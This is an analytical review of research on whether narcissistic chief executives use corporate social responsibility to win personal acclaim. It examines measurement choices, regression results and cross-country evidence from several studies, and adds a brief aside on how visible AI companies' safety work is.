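# CEO narcissism and attention-seeking corporate responsibility

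## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

In management research, CEO narcissism means a chief executive's inflated self-view and a need for others to confirm it. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) means company activity beyond what the law requires that benefits people other than the owners, such as charitable giving or making a factory safer than the rules demand. Some researchers argue that companies with more narcissistic chief executives do more CSR, particularly the kind that outsiders notice, because the chief executive wants personal admiration. They also argue that the company benefits less from the effort as a result. Petrenko, Aime and colleagues (2016), in *Corporate Social Responsibility or CEO Narcissism*, made the central argument that CSR can be a response to a leader's need for attention.

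The claim bundles four statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Narcissistic chief executives do more CSR than other chief executives.
2. They favour visible work, meaning responsible activity that outsiders notice and credit to the leader (donations, pledges, public statements), over low-visibility work such as workplace safety, internal controls and security.
3. They do it for acclaim.
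4. The firm gains less from it than it would from similar activity under another leader.

A leader who craves admiration might increase every kind of CSR evenly, since a reputation for thoroughness also brings praise. Another might favour donations because they are quick to arrange and easy to stop, not because they win applause. Vanity need not cost shareholders anything, since a hospital wing named after the chief executive can still win the company customers. Motive is the hardest of the four to establish because researchers have company records but no access to anyone's reasons. They have to look for patterns that seeking applause would produce and other motives would not.

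### Why a leader's personality should show in a company's conduct

The claim assumes that one person's character can shape the behaviour of an organisation with thousands of employees, an idea from the upper echelons theory that Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. Before then, according to Bekos and Chari's *Upper Echelons Theory* (2026), many scholars thought managers had little influence on what companies did, because organisations change slowly and their surroundings constrain them. Hambrick's *Upper echelons theory* (2007) restates the theory's premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret a situation, and therefore what they choose.

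Hambrick and Mason started from bounded rationality, the idea that people facing a complicated decision cannot take in everything relevant and so fall back on experience and mental shortcuts. An executive's background and values then act as a screen between the situation and the decision. The executive first looks in some directions and not others, then notices only part of what is in view, and finally interprets that part in light of what he or she already believes. Suppose a flood hits a town where a company runs a plant. Given the same facts, one chief executive may see mainly an interrupted supply line and another a chance to hand over a relief cheque in front of cameras, so they would spend the company's money differently.

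An executive's personality can affect decisions only where the executive has room to choose. Bekos and Chari call this room managerial discretion and treat it as the main limit on the theory. Managers have more of it at a computer company, for instance, than at a natural gas company. CSR is voluntary by definition, so executives should have a good deal of discretion over it. Still, as Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) point out in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, chief executives typically depend on others in the company to bring them investment proposals, and they need the board's approval for large outlays.

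Hambrick and Mason also expected the make-up of the whole top management team to predict a company's behaviour better than the chief executive's traits alone. That is a reason to expect the chief executive's narcissism to have modest effects on CSR, even if the claim is right. Most research on narcissism and CSR has still focused on the chief executive.

### Narcissism, hubris and celebrity

Psychiatrists diagnose narcissistic personality disorder from criteria that include a grandiose sense of self-importance, a need for excessive admiration and a lack of empathy. Organisational psychologists use "narcissism" to mean a fairly stable personality trait that everyone has to some degree, as Braun (2017) explains in *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations*. Researchers who rank chief executives by narcissism are comparing levels of this trait, not diagnosing a disorder.

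The standard questionnaire for the trait, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, has four components:

- a sense of entitlement and a readiness to exploit others
- a wish to lead and hold authority
- a feeling of superiority
- self-absorption

Few chief executives of large public companies will take a narcissism test, so researchers estimate the trait from indirect evidence such as photographs and pay, as Chatterjee and Hambrick first did in *It's all about me* (2007).

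*Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024; TMT stands for top management team) uses a definition of narcissism that begins with "a grandiose yet fragile sense of self". This fragility distinguishes high narcissism from secure self-esteem. Narcissists think very highly of themselves, but they need to hear it from others repeatedly to sustain the belief. The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg calls the praise and attention they need "narcissistic supply".

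CSR looks like a good source of admiration for a narcissistic CEO. Tang, Mack and Chen (2018), in *The differential effects of CEO narcissism and hubris on corporate social responsibility*, give three reasons. Most of the people a company deals with approve of CSR. The press tends to write favourably about companies with a good CSR record. And people habitually credit the CEO for what a company does, so they admire the CEO for a corporate donation even though the money was the shareholders'.

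In a theory developed to explain risk-taking, not CSR, Chatterjee and Hambrick expected highly narcissistic chief executives to respond strongly to praise and only weakly to objective measures of company performance. If the same holds for CSR, such a leader would keep paying for a programme that earned good press but did nothing for the business. The argument that seeking acclaim leads to a poor return for the firm depends on this assumption, because a leader who wanted applause but also watched the accounts would drop the programme.

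Hubris is easily confused with narcissism. It means exaggerated confidence in one's own judgment, without the need for applause. Narcissistic and hubristic leaders both overrate themselves, and researchers expect both to be equally bold in matters such as large acquisitions. CSR is useful for telling the two traits apart because Tang and colleagues expect them to have opposite effects on it. They expect hubristic chief executives to do less CSR, because leaders who believe their own abilities will make the company succeed see less reason to court employees, customers or communities. They expect narcissistic chief executives to do more because narcissists want an audience.

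Some researchers avoid the word hubris. Chatterjee and Hambrick prefer to speak of degrees of confidence, because nobody can call confidence excessive without knowing the odds of the decision. The odds of a coin toss are known, so a bet on one can be called overconfident, but it is much harder to say this of an acquisition before the results are in, and unfair to say it only afterwards. The objection has force, but it doesn't undermine the distinction that matters here, which depends on whether the leader needs applause, not on whether the confidence was justified.

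CEO celebrity differs from both because it depends on how the public responds to a chief executive. Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues, writing for the London School of Economics' business blog, describe it as the breadth of attention and the positive emotional response that a chief executive receives from the public. Journalists do much to create it. In Hayward, Rindova and Pollock's model in *Believing one's own press*, a company acts in a distinctive and consistent way, and journalists attribute its actions to the chief executive's will more than the facts warrant. A chief executive can therefore be a celebrity or a narcissist without being both.

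Leaders can also seek fame, for example by promoting themselves in press releases. This makes narcissism and celebrity hard to separate in the data, because Chatterjee and Hambrick take a chief executive's prominence in press releases as a sign of narcissism, while Lovelace and colleagues treat self-promotion there as a route to celebrity.

### How raters and researchers score responsibility

Comparing how much CSR companies do requires turning many different activities into a number. Much of the research on American companies relies on ratings from Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini, or KLD, which the financial data company MSCI now publishes. The ratings cover seven categories: community, corporate governance, diversity, employee relations, environment, human rights and product. Each category has separate lists of possible strengths and concerns. Under employee relations, for example, MSCI (2019)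 lists developing staff skills as a strength and problems over collective bargaining and unions as a concern. According to *ESG Ratings* (2022), an explainer on environmental, social and governance ratings, a company gets a 1 on an item if it has done the good or bad deed in question and a 0 otherwise. A small gift can therefore count the same as an enormous one.

Researchers, not KLD, add the items up into a total, and they have to choose how. Tang and colleagues subtracted the number of concerns from the number of strengths in each category. They then standardised each result by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the observations differ. Finally, they added the seven standardised scores with equal weight.

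An example with invented numbers shows what such a total leaves out. Two companies differ in only two categories, and every item counts as one point for now.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Community strengths (all from donations) | 3 | 0 |
| Community concerns | 0 | 0 |
| Employee strengths (all from workplace safety) | 0 | 3 |
| Employee concerns | 1 | 1 |
| **Total: strengths minus concerns** | **2** | **2** |

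Firm A gives money away but has done nothing for its workers' safety, while firm B has improved safety but gives no money away. The two look equally responsible to anyone who sees only their totals. If a new chief executive turned a company like B into one like A, a study of totals would show no change, even though the claim predicts this shift towards visible work.

Standardising the scores does not solve the problem, and it can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to either firm. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points for community scores and 1 point for employee scores. Firm A's three community points are now worth 2, and its employee concern reduces its total to 1, while Firm B still has 2. Subtracting the averages doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes both firms' totals by the same amount. B has pulled ahead only because companies in general differ more in their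 community scores than in their employee scores.

Other researchers dispute both steps of this method. Mattingly and Berman (2006), in *Measurement Of Corporate Social Action*, concluded that good and bad conduct are distinct and that researchers should not combine them. This objection matters for the claim because a leader seeking applause could add strengths without removing any concerns. The objection is also why some researchers score corporate social irresponsibility, meaning conduct that harms employees, customers, communities or the environment, separately from CSR.

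An article presented by Social Science Space (2016) proposes weighting each category in proportion to the scrutiny it gets from the media and campaign groups. That may be sensible for measuring a company's reputation, but for the present question it would make the score depend on visibility. If journalists wrote more about donations than about factory safety, firm A would score higher than firm B.

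KLD's rating items may also be a poor guide to companies' conduct. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility* that KLD's ratings of environmental concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, but its ratings of environmental strengths did not accurately predict later pollution or violations.

### How to read a coefficient

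Most of the studies use firm-years, each of which is one company observed in one year. Tang and colleagues had 769 of them, from 235 companies and 266 chief executives between 2003 and 2010. A regression produces a coefficient, which estimates how much higher or lower the CSR score tends to be when the narcissism score is one unit higher and everything else in the equation, such as the company's profitability, is the same.

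With a hypothetical coefficient of 0.1, one more unit of narcissism would go with a CSR score 0.1 higher. Whether that is a lot depends on the scale. The total of seven standardised scores, if they were independent, would have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so 0.1 would be small by comparison. The p-value is how often chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero, so even a small effect can have a very low p-value.

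Some studies also report an interaction, which is a coefficient for how much the effect of narcissism changes with some other condition. None of these numbers alone is enough to establish a cause, because a board that already wants a conspicuously generous company may seek out a showy chief executive.

### Three positions, and why AI developers come into it

Petrenko and colleagues argue that narcissistic chief executives use corporate social responsibility (CSR) to win personal acclaim. A rival view, which underlies *How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities* (2025), is that these leaders do whatever their audience praises, so their choice of CSR differs from country to country. Sceptics doubt that photographs, press releases and pay measure narcissism, and suspect that the studies have measured something else, such as a leader's power within the company.

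The dispute matters for companies that develop advanced AI because much of their safety work fits the definition of CSR, in that it goes beyond what the law requires and benefits people other than the owners. Outsiders can easily see some of this work, such as a pledge or a chief executive's speech about risk, but can see almost nothing of other parts, such as protecting a model from theft or controlling which employees can switch off a safeguard. The field also has famous leaders. Lovelace and colleagues use Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, as an example of a celebrity chief executive, a label that refers to public attention and not to his personality. If famous leaders of AI companies chose safety work for the attention it brought them, their companies' announcements would outpace their security and internal controls, and outsiders would have trouble telling because they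 mostly see the announcements.

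## The case that narcissistic chief executives use responsibility to win acclaim

A large donation can benefit both the company that pays for it and the chief executive who announces it. The acclaim view depends on the benefit to the chief executive, and Tang and colleagues offer evidence that chief executives can expect one.

To show how widely people approve of CSR, they cite a 2010 United Nations survey in which 93% of chief executives called it important or very important to their company's future success. They also cite a consumer survey in which 88% of respondents wanted companies to improve society and the environment while pursuing their business goals. Such answers are easy to give and may be a poor guide to what people buy, but the argument depends only on people approving of CSR.

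The approval reaches the chief executive largely through the press. Newspapers tend to print what fits their readers' beliefs, which gives reporters a reason to write favourably about generous companies. Readers then credit the person at the top, an example of what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain an outcome by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. Tang and colleagues quote an investment manager, Steve Milloy, who said that when a chief executive gives away the shareholders' money, the honour goes to "the CEO" rather than the company.

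The chief executive also tends to benefit sooner than the company. Coverage of a large gift can appear within days, while any gain to the company, through employees who stay longer or customers who return, comes later and is uncertain and hard to trace to the gift. A board therefore can't easily tell a wasteful programme from a sound one that hasn't produced results yet, which gives a chief executive who enjoys the coverage time to continue.

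Chief executives seem to have enough influence over CSR for their wishes to matter. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, attributed about 30% of the variation in companies' CSR to the chief executive. *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a working paper on executives who own luxury assets, puts the figure at 63%. Such estimates can credit chief executives with things about the company that merely stayed the same during their tenure, so 63% may be too high, but even 30% leaves room for narcissism to matter.

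Chief executives are less certain to benefit personally from CSR than this argument assumes. Hubbard (2017), who studied how boards decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, points out that researchers know little about how CSR affects the chief executives who promote it. When profits fall, directors may hold CSR spending against a chief executive even if the public liked it.

### Rating leaders from videos

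Petrenko and colleagues estimated narcissism by having outsiders rate videos of chief executives. According to slides by one of the four researchers, Aime (2016), they randomly sampled companies from the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, and studied their 2007 chief executives. They chose or edited publicly available videos so that nobody mentioned a name, and the raters scored the executives on established psychological scales. Leaving out the names made it harder to score someone by reputation, although a rater could still recognise a famous face.

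A rater who watches a video sees how an executive talks and behaves, whereas a high salary may show only that the executive is powerful. The video ratings correlated at 0.404 with the older index, which was built from photographs, press releases and pay; a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Petrenko and colleagues found support for a positive effect of CEO narcissism on both the level and profile of CSR. The effect on profile is stronger evidence of attention-seeking, since someone looking for admiration should care which activities the company takes up.

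### Why the company might gain less

They also found that narcissism weakened the link between CSR and the company's performance. In a regression, a result like this comes from an interaction:

performance = a + b × CSR + c × narcissism + d × (CSR × narcissism)

One more unit of CSR is then associated with a change in performance of b + d × narcissism. If d is negative, this change gets smaller as narcissism rises. With invented values of 0.5 for b and −0.3 for d, an extra unit of CSR is associated with 0.5 more units of performance under a leader of average narcissism, scored 0, but only 0.2 more under a leader who scores 1.

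Petrenko and colleagues draw on agency theory, which deals with managers who pursue their own interests at the owners' expense. On that view, the leader has spent the shareholders' money to win acclaim. But the payoff could shrink for several reasons, not all of which involve waste.

The obvious explanation is overspending. If a company adopts its most useful programmes first, a leader who keeps adding more will get less and less from each new one. In that case, narcissism should make no difference to the payoff among companies that do the same amount of CSR.

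A leader might instead spend a sensible amount on the wrong things, such as a gala rather than training that would have kept skilled staff, and so get a lower payoff from the same spending. The effect on profile makes this plausible, because a leader who picks projects for attention isn't picking them for their return. Or the projects may be fine, but employees and customers may think less of the company when they see the leader taking the credit.

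CSR might also track profit less closely under narcissistic chief executives even if they waste no money on it. Profitable companies do more CSR partly because they can afford it, so some of the link runs from profit to CSR. Chatterjee and Hambrick expected narcissists to respond only weakly to objective measures of performance. If they do, an ordinary leader would cut CSR after a bad year while a narcissistic one carried on, which would weaken the link even if every programme worked equally well. Measuring performance a year or more after the CSR reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because profitable companies tend to stay profitable.

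*CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility* treats chief executives who own relatively many luxury assets as materialistic, and reports lower CSR scores at their companies. CSR was on average unrelated to profitability at those companies, but was associated with higher profitability under other leaders. A weak link between CSR and profit can therefore occur where leaders do less CSR than their peers, so it doesn't by itself show that leaders are overspending on CSR.

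Hubbard notes that earlier research had not found a clear, consistent link between CSR and financial performance, which makes it hard to say what relationship narcissism is weakening. Among the explanations that involve waste, poor choice of projects is better supported than overspending because it fits narcissism's effect on the profile of CSR. The performance result could also come from a leader who chose projects well but ignored profit.

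### More CSR from narcissists, less from the overconfident

Tang and colleagues tested the claim in 2018 on companies in the S&P 1500, a stock index that includes many companies smaller than those in the Fortune 500. They used a different measure of narcissism, based on the chief executive's photograph in annual reports, prominence in press releases, and cash and non-cash pay relative to the company's other top executives. To score hubris, they counted words suggesting confidence and words suggesting caution, such as "conservative" and "frugal", near the chief executive's name in the business press. They subtracted the caution count from the confidence count and divided the result by the total of both.

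Each additional unit of narcissism was associated with a later CSR score 0.119 higher (p = .049), just within the conventional .05 threshold for significance. Adding hubris to the equation lowered the estimate to 0.112 and moved it just outside that threshold (p = .057). The two estimates are practically the same, but a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence on its own. Hubris had a clearer effect in the opposite direction (−0.200, p = .004).

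The narcissism effect is also small. The score averages four standardised items, so one unit is at least a full standard deviation, but a score one unit higher is associated with a CSR total only about a twentieth of a standard deviation higher. But the regression controls for the previous year's CSR, so the estimate covers a single year's effect, which could accumulate over a long tenure.

Tang and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which sensibly removes lasting differences between companies but leaves little variation in narcissism to study. Their 235 companies had only 266 chief executives, so the data contain about 31 changes of leader. Most of the companies had the same chief executive in every year observed, and that person's narcissism score could change only if their photograph, press mentions or relative pay changed. If narcissism is a fairly stable trait, most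 of those changes in score do not reflect changes in narcissism.

### How leaders respond to companies they know

The better evidence in the 2018 study comes from a more specific prediction. Many companies share directors (a board interlock), and chief executives learn through them what other companies are doing. A leader who wants to stand out gains little from funding a scholarship programme if several linked companies already fund one. Tang and colleagues therefore expected narcissistic chief executives to do more CSR when linked companies did less, and vice versa.

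For each company and year, the researchers counted the linked companies with higher CSR scores than the company's own and those with lower scores. They then estimated how the effects of narcissism and hubris changed with each additional linked company.

| Change in the effect on CSR | Per linked company with a lower score | Per linked company with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | +0.024 (p = .026) | −0.032 (p = .005) |
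| Hubris | −0.019 (p = .049) | no significant change |

Four additional linked companies with higher scores would reduce the narcissism effect by 0.128, enough to eliminate the average effect of 0.119.

This pattern is better evidence of a wish to stand out than the main effect is, because many other things could produce the main effect. A narcissistic leader may be more active in everything, or may have the power to fund a private enthusiasm, but neither gives the leader a reason to do less CSR when acquaintances do more. Leaders who learn from other companies, or who fear looking stingy beside them, should do more CSR as those companies do more. A leader who wants to be noticed has a reason to do less as others do more, and this decrease showed up clearly only in the categories of CSR that kept or gained press coverage.

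Hubristic leaders had the same kind of information as narcissistic ones but used it differently. When linked companies did less CSR, hubristic leaders did even less, as if this confirmed that it was unnecessary. They showed no clear reaction when linked companies did more.

An earlier study, *How CEO Hubris Affects Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility* (2015), gives further reasons why hubris should reduce CSR. Tang, Qian and colleagues argued that hubristic chief executives overrate their company's resources as well as themselves, and that they see less need for the protection of a good record because they expect to handle any trouble alone. Such a record can work like insurance, since people are more forgiving of a responsible company when something goes wrong.

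One study covered 1,925 firm-years from 2001 to 2010, spanning 397 companies and 464 chief executives, and scored good conduct (CSR strengths) and bad conduct (concerns) separately. From the least to the most hubristic fifth of chief executives, strengths fell by about 4.5% of the sample average and concerns rose by about 4.1%. If this is because hubristic chief executives feel less dependent on others, hubris should have a larger effect at companies with plenty of cash, which do depend less on others. The effect on strengths was larger at those companies, but cash made no clear difference to the effect on concerns, so the support for this explanation is partial.

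The contrast between narcissistic and hubristic leaders supports the acclaim view. If high self-regard were enough to increase CSR, hubristic leaders would also do more of it, but they do less. The most obvious remaining difference is the narcissist's need for an audience. However, the hubris score depends on journalists' choice of words. The words that lowered it included "reliable" and "steady", which reporters may well use for the head of a company that treats people properly. A company's good conduct could therefore lower its leader's hubris score.

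A more serious problem with the peer test is how Tang and colleagues counted linked companies. They compared each one with the company's own score, so the counts can change even when the linked companies' scores stay the same. Suppose a company scores 3 and its four linked companies score 1, 2, 4 and 5. Two are below it and two are above. If the company raises its own score to 4.5, three are below it and one is above.

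Having many linked companies with lower scores is thus partly a sign that a company already does a lot of CSR. Narcissistic leaders might simply be more stubborn than others about keeping CSR at its existing level, whether high or low. The regression could then produce coefficients with the same signs even if no leader paid attention to anyone else. Tang and colleagues controlled for the previous year's CSR, but that control assumes that CSR carries over equally strongly under every leader.

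Gupta (2018) found that Fortune 500 companies were less likely to imitate another company's CSR if that company had a narcissistic chief executive. A narcissist's company might therefore stand out because others declined to copy it, not because its leader sought out CSR that few others were doing. Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking what narcissistic leaders do after a linked company raises its CSR for its own reasons.

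### Talk of virtue and spending in India

If narcissistic chief executives want admiration, they can be expected to talk about their company's good conduct. In *CEO Narcissism and CSR*, Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2024) examined whether such talk links narcissism to CSR spending. They expected narcissistic chief executives to advertise the company's virtue and then spend on CSR to live up to those claims.

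Their final sample had 4,400 firm-years, from 880 Indian companies between 2014 and 2018. They measured narcissism much as Tang and colleagues did. They used software to count words associated with virtues such as integrity, courage and empathy in the companies' letters to shareholders, and divided each count by the length of the letter. They measured CSR as spending relative to the company's total assets.

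Each additional unit of narcissism was associated with 0.098 more units of virtue talk, and each additional unit of virtue talk with 0.101 more units of CSR spending. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of narcissism's effect on spending that passes through talk. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya estimate this effect at 0.0098, which is very small, though its confidence interval of 0.0021 to 0.0175 excludes zero. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.0120 against 0.0105, where institutional investors such as mutual funds owned more of the company. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya take this as a sign that such investors hold leaders to their word.

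Agnihotri and Bhattacharya expect less decoupling, a gap between a company's words and its conduct, from narcissistic chief executives, because being caught would damage the image these leaders depend on. This argument goes against the most cynical version of the acclaim view, in which a vain leader makes fine promises and does nothing. A craving for praise could make a leader keep promises, at least where others can check. The two researchers did not separate CSR aimed at outsiders from CSR inside the company, so their results can't show whether narcissists neglect promises that nobody checks.

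Indian law complicates the result. A 2013 act required companies above certain thresholds to spend 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on CSR, and many failed to comply. Some of the spending in the study was therefore legally required. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya found that companies with narcissistic leaders fell short of the required amount by less than others did. Fear of public embarrassment could explain this, but so could taking legal advice seriously.

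The order of events is also uncertain. A chief executive may praise the company's values in a letter to shareholders because the company has already decided to spend more on CSR. Word counts also do not show whether a leader means what the letter says. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya state that narcissistic leaders talk of virtue to attract stakeholders and not out of belief, but they take this claim from earlier work in psychology, not from their own data.

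### Inferring the motive

None of these studies observed a motive, and the wish for acclaim can explain opposite results. Al-Shammari, Rasheed and Banerjee (2022), in *Are All Narcissistic CEOs Socially Responsible*, found that among Fortune 500 companies from 2006 to 2013, CSR rose with narcissism up to a point and then fell. They suggest that the most narcissistic leaders turn to actions that attract more attention than CSR does. They may be right, but if both more and less CSR can be signs of attention-seeking, no level of CSR could count against the theory. Researchers can test it only if they say in advance which actions attract more attention.

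Cambridge Judge Business School's *Narcissism and downsizing* describes research based partly on videos of 302 Fortune 500 chief executives. Politically liberal leaders tended to do more CSR and conservative leaders tended to cut more jobs, but narcissism strengthened only the first tendency. This fits a search for acclaim, since layoffs win few admirers. If narcissism simply gave leaders the nerve to act on their beliefs, it should have strengthened both tendencies. The researchers themselves suggest that self-aggrandising leaders damage their relationships within the company and meet resistance, which is milder when the project is popular. That would explain the difference whether or not the leaders want acclaim.

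Tang and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They call for surveys and experiments with more direct measures of personality, and would prefer a study that randomly assigned chief executives to companies. In defence of their findings, they point out that besides showing that narcissists do more CSR, they predicted how applause-seeking and overconfident leaders would each respond to the same news about other companies, and the two groups differed as predicted. They also argue that the matching of leaders to companies is less of a problem for this kind of test. For instance, a board's taste for showy leaders and conspicuous generosity wouldn't by itself explain why the leader holds back when linked companies do more.

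This is a reasonable way to study a motive that nobody can observe, and it gives the acclaim explanation stronger support than the main effect alone would. The evidence would be more convincing if the count of linked companies did not depend on the company's own CSR score.

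## The case that they do whatever their audience praises

According to the rival to the acclaim view, narcissistic chief executives still use CSR to win praise, but this doesn't have to lead to showy or wasteful projects, because people admire different things. A leader will donate if the people whose opinion matters to the leader applaud donations, but will spend ten years working on a factory's emissions if that impresses them more.

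The two views have different implications for a board. If a narcissistic CEO's need for praise leads to gestures wherever the company is, a board that dislikes gestures should avoid appointing narcissists. If the CEO does whatever the audience praises, the board could appoint a narcissist and make sure that the right things earn praise.

Tine Buyl, Boris Lokshin and Christophe Boone tested the second view in *How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs' CSR activities* to explain why earlier results were so weak. A meta-analysis by Wang, Devine and colleagues (2024) had found only a small positive effect of narcissism on total CSR. That average could hide large effects if narcissistic leaders do more of one activity in some countries and more of another elsewhere.

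### Two kinds of economy

Buyl and her co-authors used a distinction that Peter Hall and David Soskice drew in 2001. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, companies deal with one another mainly through competition and formal contracts, and raise much of their money on the stock market. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Austria, they also depend on negotiation and long relationships with trade unions, banks and other companies.

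People in liberal and coordinated economies have reasons to admire different things. In liberal economies, the state has traditionally done less for communities, and people customarily expect the rich to give something back. Shareholders are the audience a chief executive there most needs to satisfy, and they tend to like donations, which cost little, attract good press and can stop at short notice. In coordinated economies, regulation and trade unions already provide much of the protection that a generous company might otherwise offer, and the public is more suspicious of companies that advertise their good works. Employees, lenders and officials there look for commitments built into how the company runs.

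Some direct evidence supports this contrast. Maignan and Ralston (2002) compared company websites and found that American and British firms were much keener than French and Dutch ones to present themselves as good citizens. The French and Dutch firms that did so wrote less about charity than about how they ran their own operations, such as by reducing the environmental impact of production.

Buyl and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of CSR. Corporate philanthropy means charitable donations, such as a cheque to a food bank. Strategic CSR means long, expensive work that requires changes to the organisation, such as rebuilding a production line to use less water. "Strategic" here refers to the depth of the commitment, not to an ulterior motive.

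They expected narcissistic chief executives to outdo their peers in whichever kind of corporate responsibility the local audience values. This adds a condition to the peer test that Tang and colleagues ran on American companies. Standing out from other companies wins admiration only if people already approve of the activity, so a narcissistic chief executive in Vienna would gain little by making the company the city's biggest corporate donor.

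The researchers placed each country between the two types using a coordination index that Hall and Gingerich published in 2004. It runs from 0 for the most liberal economy to 1 for the most coordinated. The United States scores 0.00, Britain 0.07, Ireland 0.29, Switzerland 0.51, Japan 0.74, Germany 0.95 and Austria 1.00.

### What narcissistic leaders did in 18 countries

The sample consisted of 148 large companies headquartered in 18 countries, all leaders in their industries by sales in Europe. They had 493 chief executives between 2002 and 2023, for a total of 2,628 firm-years. During that period, 95% of the companies changed chief executive more than once, so the researchers could compare far more leaders per company than Tang and colleagues could.

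They measured philanthropy as donations divided by sales, and strategic CSR as a weighted average of six scores from the commercial database ASSET4: resource use, emissions, environmental innovation, workforce, human rights and product responsibility. They gave each chief executive a single narcissism score based on photographs and signatures in annual reports.

For all the countries combined, narcissism had no clear effect on philanthropy (−0.05, p = .205) or on strategic CSR (−0.04, p = .494). The results changed when the researchers let the effect vary with the coordination index. The table shows the estimated change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in narcissism.

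| Value on the coordination index | Philanthropy | Strategic CSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (United States) | +14.78% (p = .065) | −3.35% (p = .002) |
| 0.03 (average liberal economy) | +13.40% (p = .080) | −3.19% (p = .002) |
| 0.75 (average coordinated economy) | −20.36% (p < .001) | +0.44% (p = .353) |
| 1.00 (Austria) | −31.75% (p < .001) | +1.59% (p = .018) |

An American company that would otherwise give $10 million would give about $11.5 million under the more narcissistic leader, while an Austrian company with the same budget would give about $6.8 million. The changes in strategic CSR are much smaller, as expected, because a new chief executive can double a donation in a week, but improving a company's emissions record takes longer.

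These results fit the prediction, but the increases are less certain than the decreases. Extra philanthropy in the United States misses the usual .05 threshold, and extra strategic CSR is close to zero in the average coordinated economy. The regression explains why. For strategic CSR, the effect of one unit of narcissism is roughly

−0.38 + 0.58 × (coordination index)

The estimate reaches zero at an index value of about 0.66, the value for the Netherlands. It is still slightly negative in Switzerland and Spain, which count as coordinated economies. It becomes clearly positive only at about 0.9 and above, a range that includes Germany and Austria, with Italy borderline.

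The stronger results are therefore about avoidance. Buyl and colleagues suggest that narcissists fear disapproval as well as crave praise, so an American leader may avoid costly long-term programmes because shareholders would complain, and a German one may avoid donations because the public would suspect self-promotion.

### Splitting the sample

The researchers also ran the analysis separately on the 57 companies from liberal economies and the 91 from coordinated ones. If the reversal is real, it should appear here too, but it mostly doesn't.

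| Effect of one unit of narcissism | Liberal economies | Coordinated economies |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | +0.24 (p = .001) | +0.11 (p = .038) |
| Strategic CSR | −0.02 (p = .903) | +0.11 (p = .062) |

In the combined analysis, narcissistic leaders in coordinated economies gave 20% less, but here they give more. In liberal economies, the fall in strategic CSR disappears. Buyl and colleagues describe these results as mostly in line with the main ones, which is fair for the increases in the main results but not for the decreases.

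Control variables may account for the discrepancy. The combined regression estimates one effect for each control variable across all countries, but several of these effects vary by country. Having a CSR committee is associated with more philanthropy in liberal economies (0.48) but makes almost no difference in coordinated ones (0.04). The same is true of the chief executive's education (0.33 against −0.01). If narcissism is correlated with these variables, their different effects across countries can show up in the combined regression as differences in how narcissists behave. Separate regressions avoid the problem, but each uses less data.

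The separate regressions also don't establish that the two groups of countries differ, because chance could easily produce the gaps between their estimates. The gap is 0.13 for both philanthropy and strategic CSR, with standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of about 0.09 and 0.15 respectively.

The researchers also repeated the analysis in three models using total dollars donated instead of donations as a share of sales. Narcissism was associated with larger donations at both low and high levels of coordination, but the increase was larger at low levels, and this difference was statistically significant in all three models. This supports a milder version of the philanthropy result, in which narcissistic leaders seem to give more money away in both kinds of economy, and perhaps more so where people admire giving.

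Donations are also hard to count. Nearly half of the firm-years, 1,255 of 2,628, had no reported philanthropy, and the researchers treated these as zero. If companies in coordinated economies give quietly because the public distrusts boasting, some of those zeros are donations that went unreported.

The main results depend heavily on Germany. The researchers dropped one country at a time and concluded that the estimates did not vary substantially. Without Germany, however, the philanthropy interaction goes from −0.40 to −0.20 and the strategic CSR interaction from 0.58 to 0.32. Both keep the predicted sign, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Some loss of precision is inevitable because Germany supplies most of the data at the top of the index, but the estimates themselves also shrink by about half. Austria has only two companies and 27 firm-years, so its figures in the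 table come largely from a line fitted to other countries.

Buyl and colleagues estimate, more reassuringly, that overturning the philanthropy result would require replacing 543 firm-years with cases in which narcissism had no effect, and overturning the strategic CSR result would require replacing 1,085. But this kind of test assumes that the replaced firm-years are spread across the whole sample. Removing just Germany's 374 firm-years makes both results statistically unclear, because they all sit at the end of the scale where the theory's prediction is most distinctive.

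The strategic CSR pattern is better supported across different ratings. It appears in five of the six ASSET4 categories, all but product responsibility, and with an alternative score built from MSCI's ratings, which correlates at only 0.35 with the ASSET4 score. The pattern is therefore unlikely to result from one rating company's methods, but the MSCI analysis uses the same countries and combined regression, so it shares their weaknesses.

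The way leaders and companies are matched could bias these results too, because the regressions adjust for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies. To address this, the researchers first predicted which companies would appoint a narcissistic leader, partly from the value of the company's art collection. This method works only if art collections have no other connection with CSR, which is doubtful for philanthropy because a company that buys art for prestige may well sponsor museums for the same reason.

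Support for the audience view is uneven. The evidence that narcissistic leaders give more to charity is fairly good, but the acclaim view predicts that too. Evidence that they do more lasting work where people value it would distinguish the two views, but it consists of a small effect at p = .062 in one group of countries and a combined regression that relies on the German data.

### Nobody measured the applause

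All of these results assume that the location of a company's headquarters indicates whom its chief executive wants to impress. Location is a rough guide for companies this large. Every American company in the sample sells heavily in Europe, and its chief executive may care what Europeans think. Within a single country, a chief executive may care more about the opinion of other chief executives than about that of the public.

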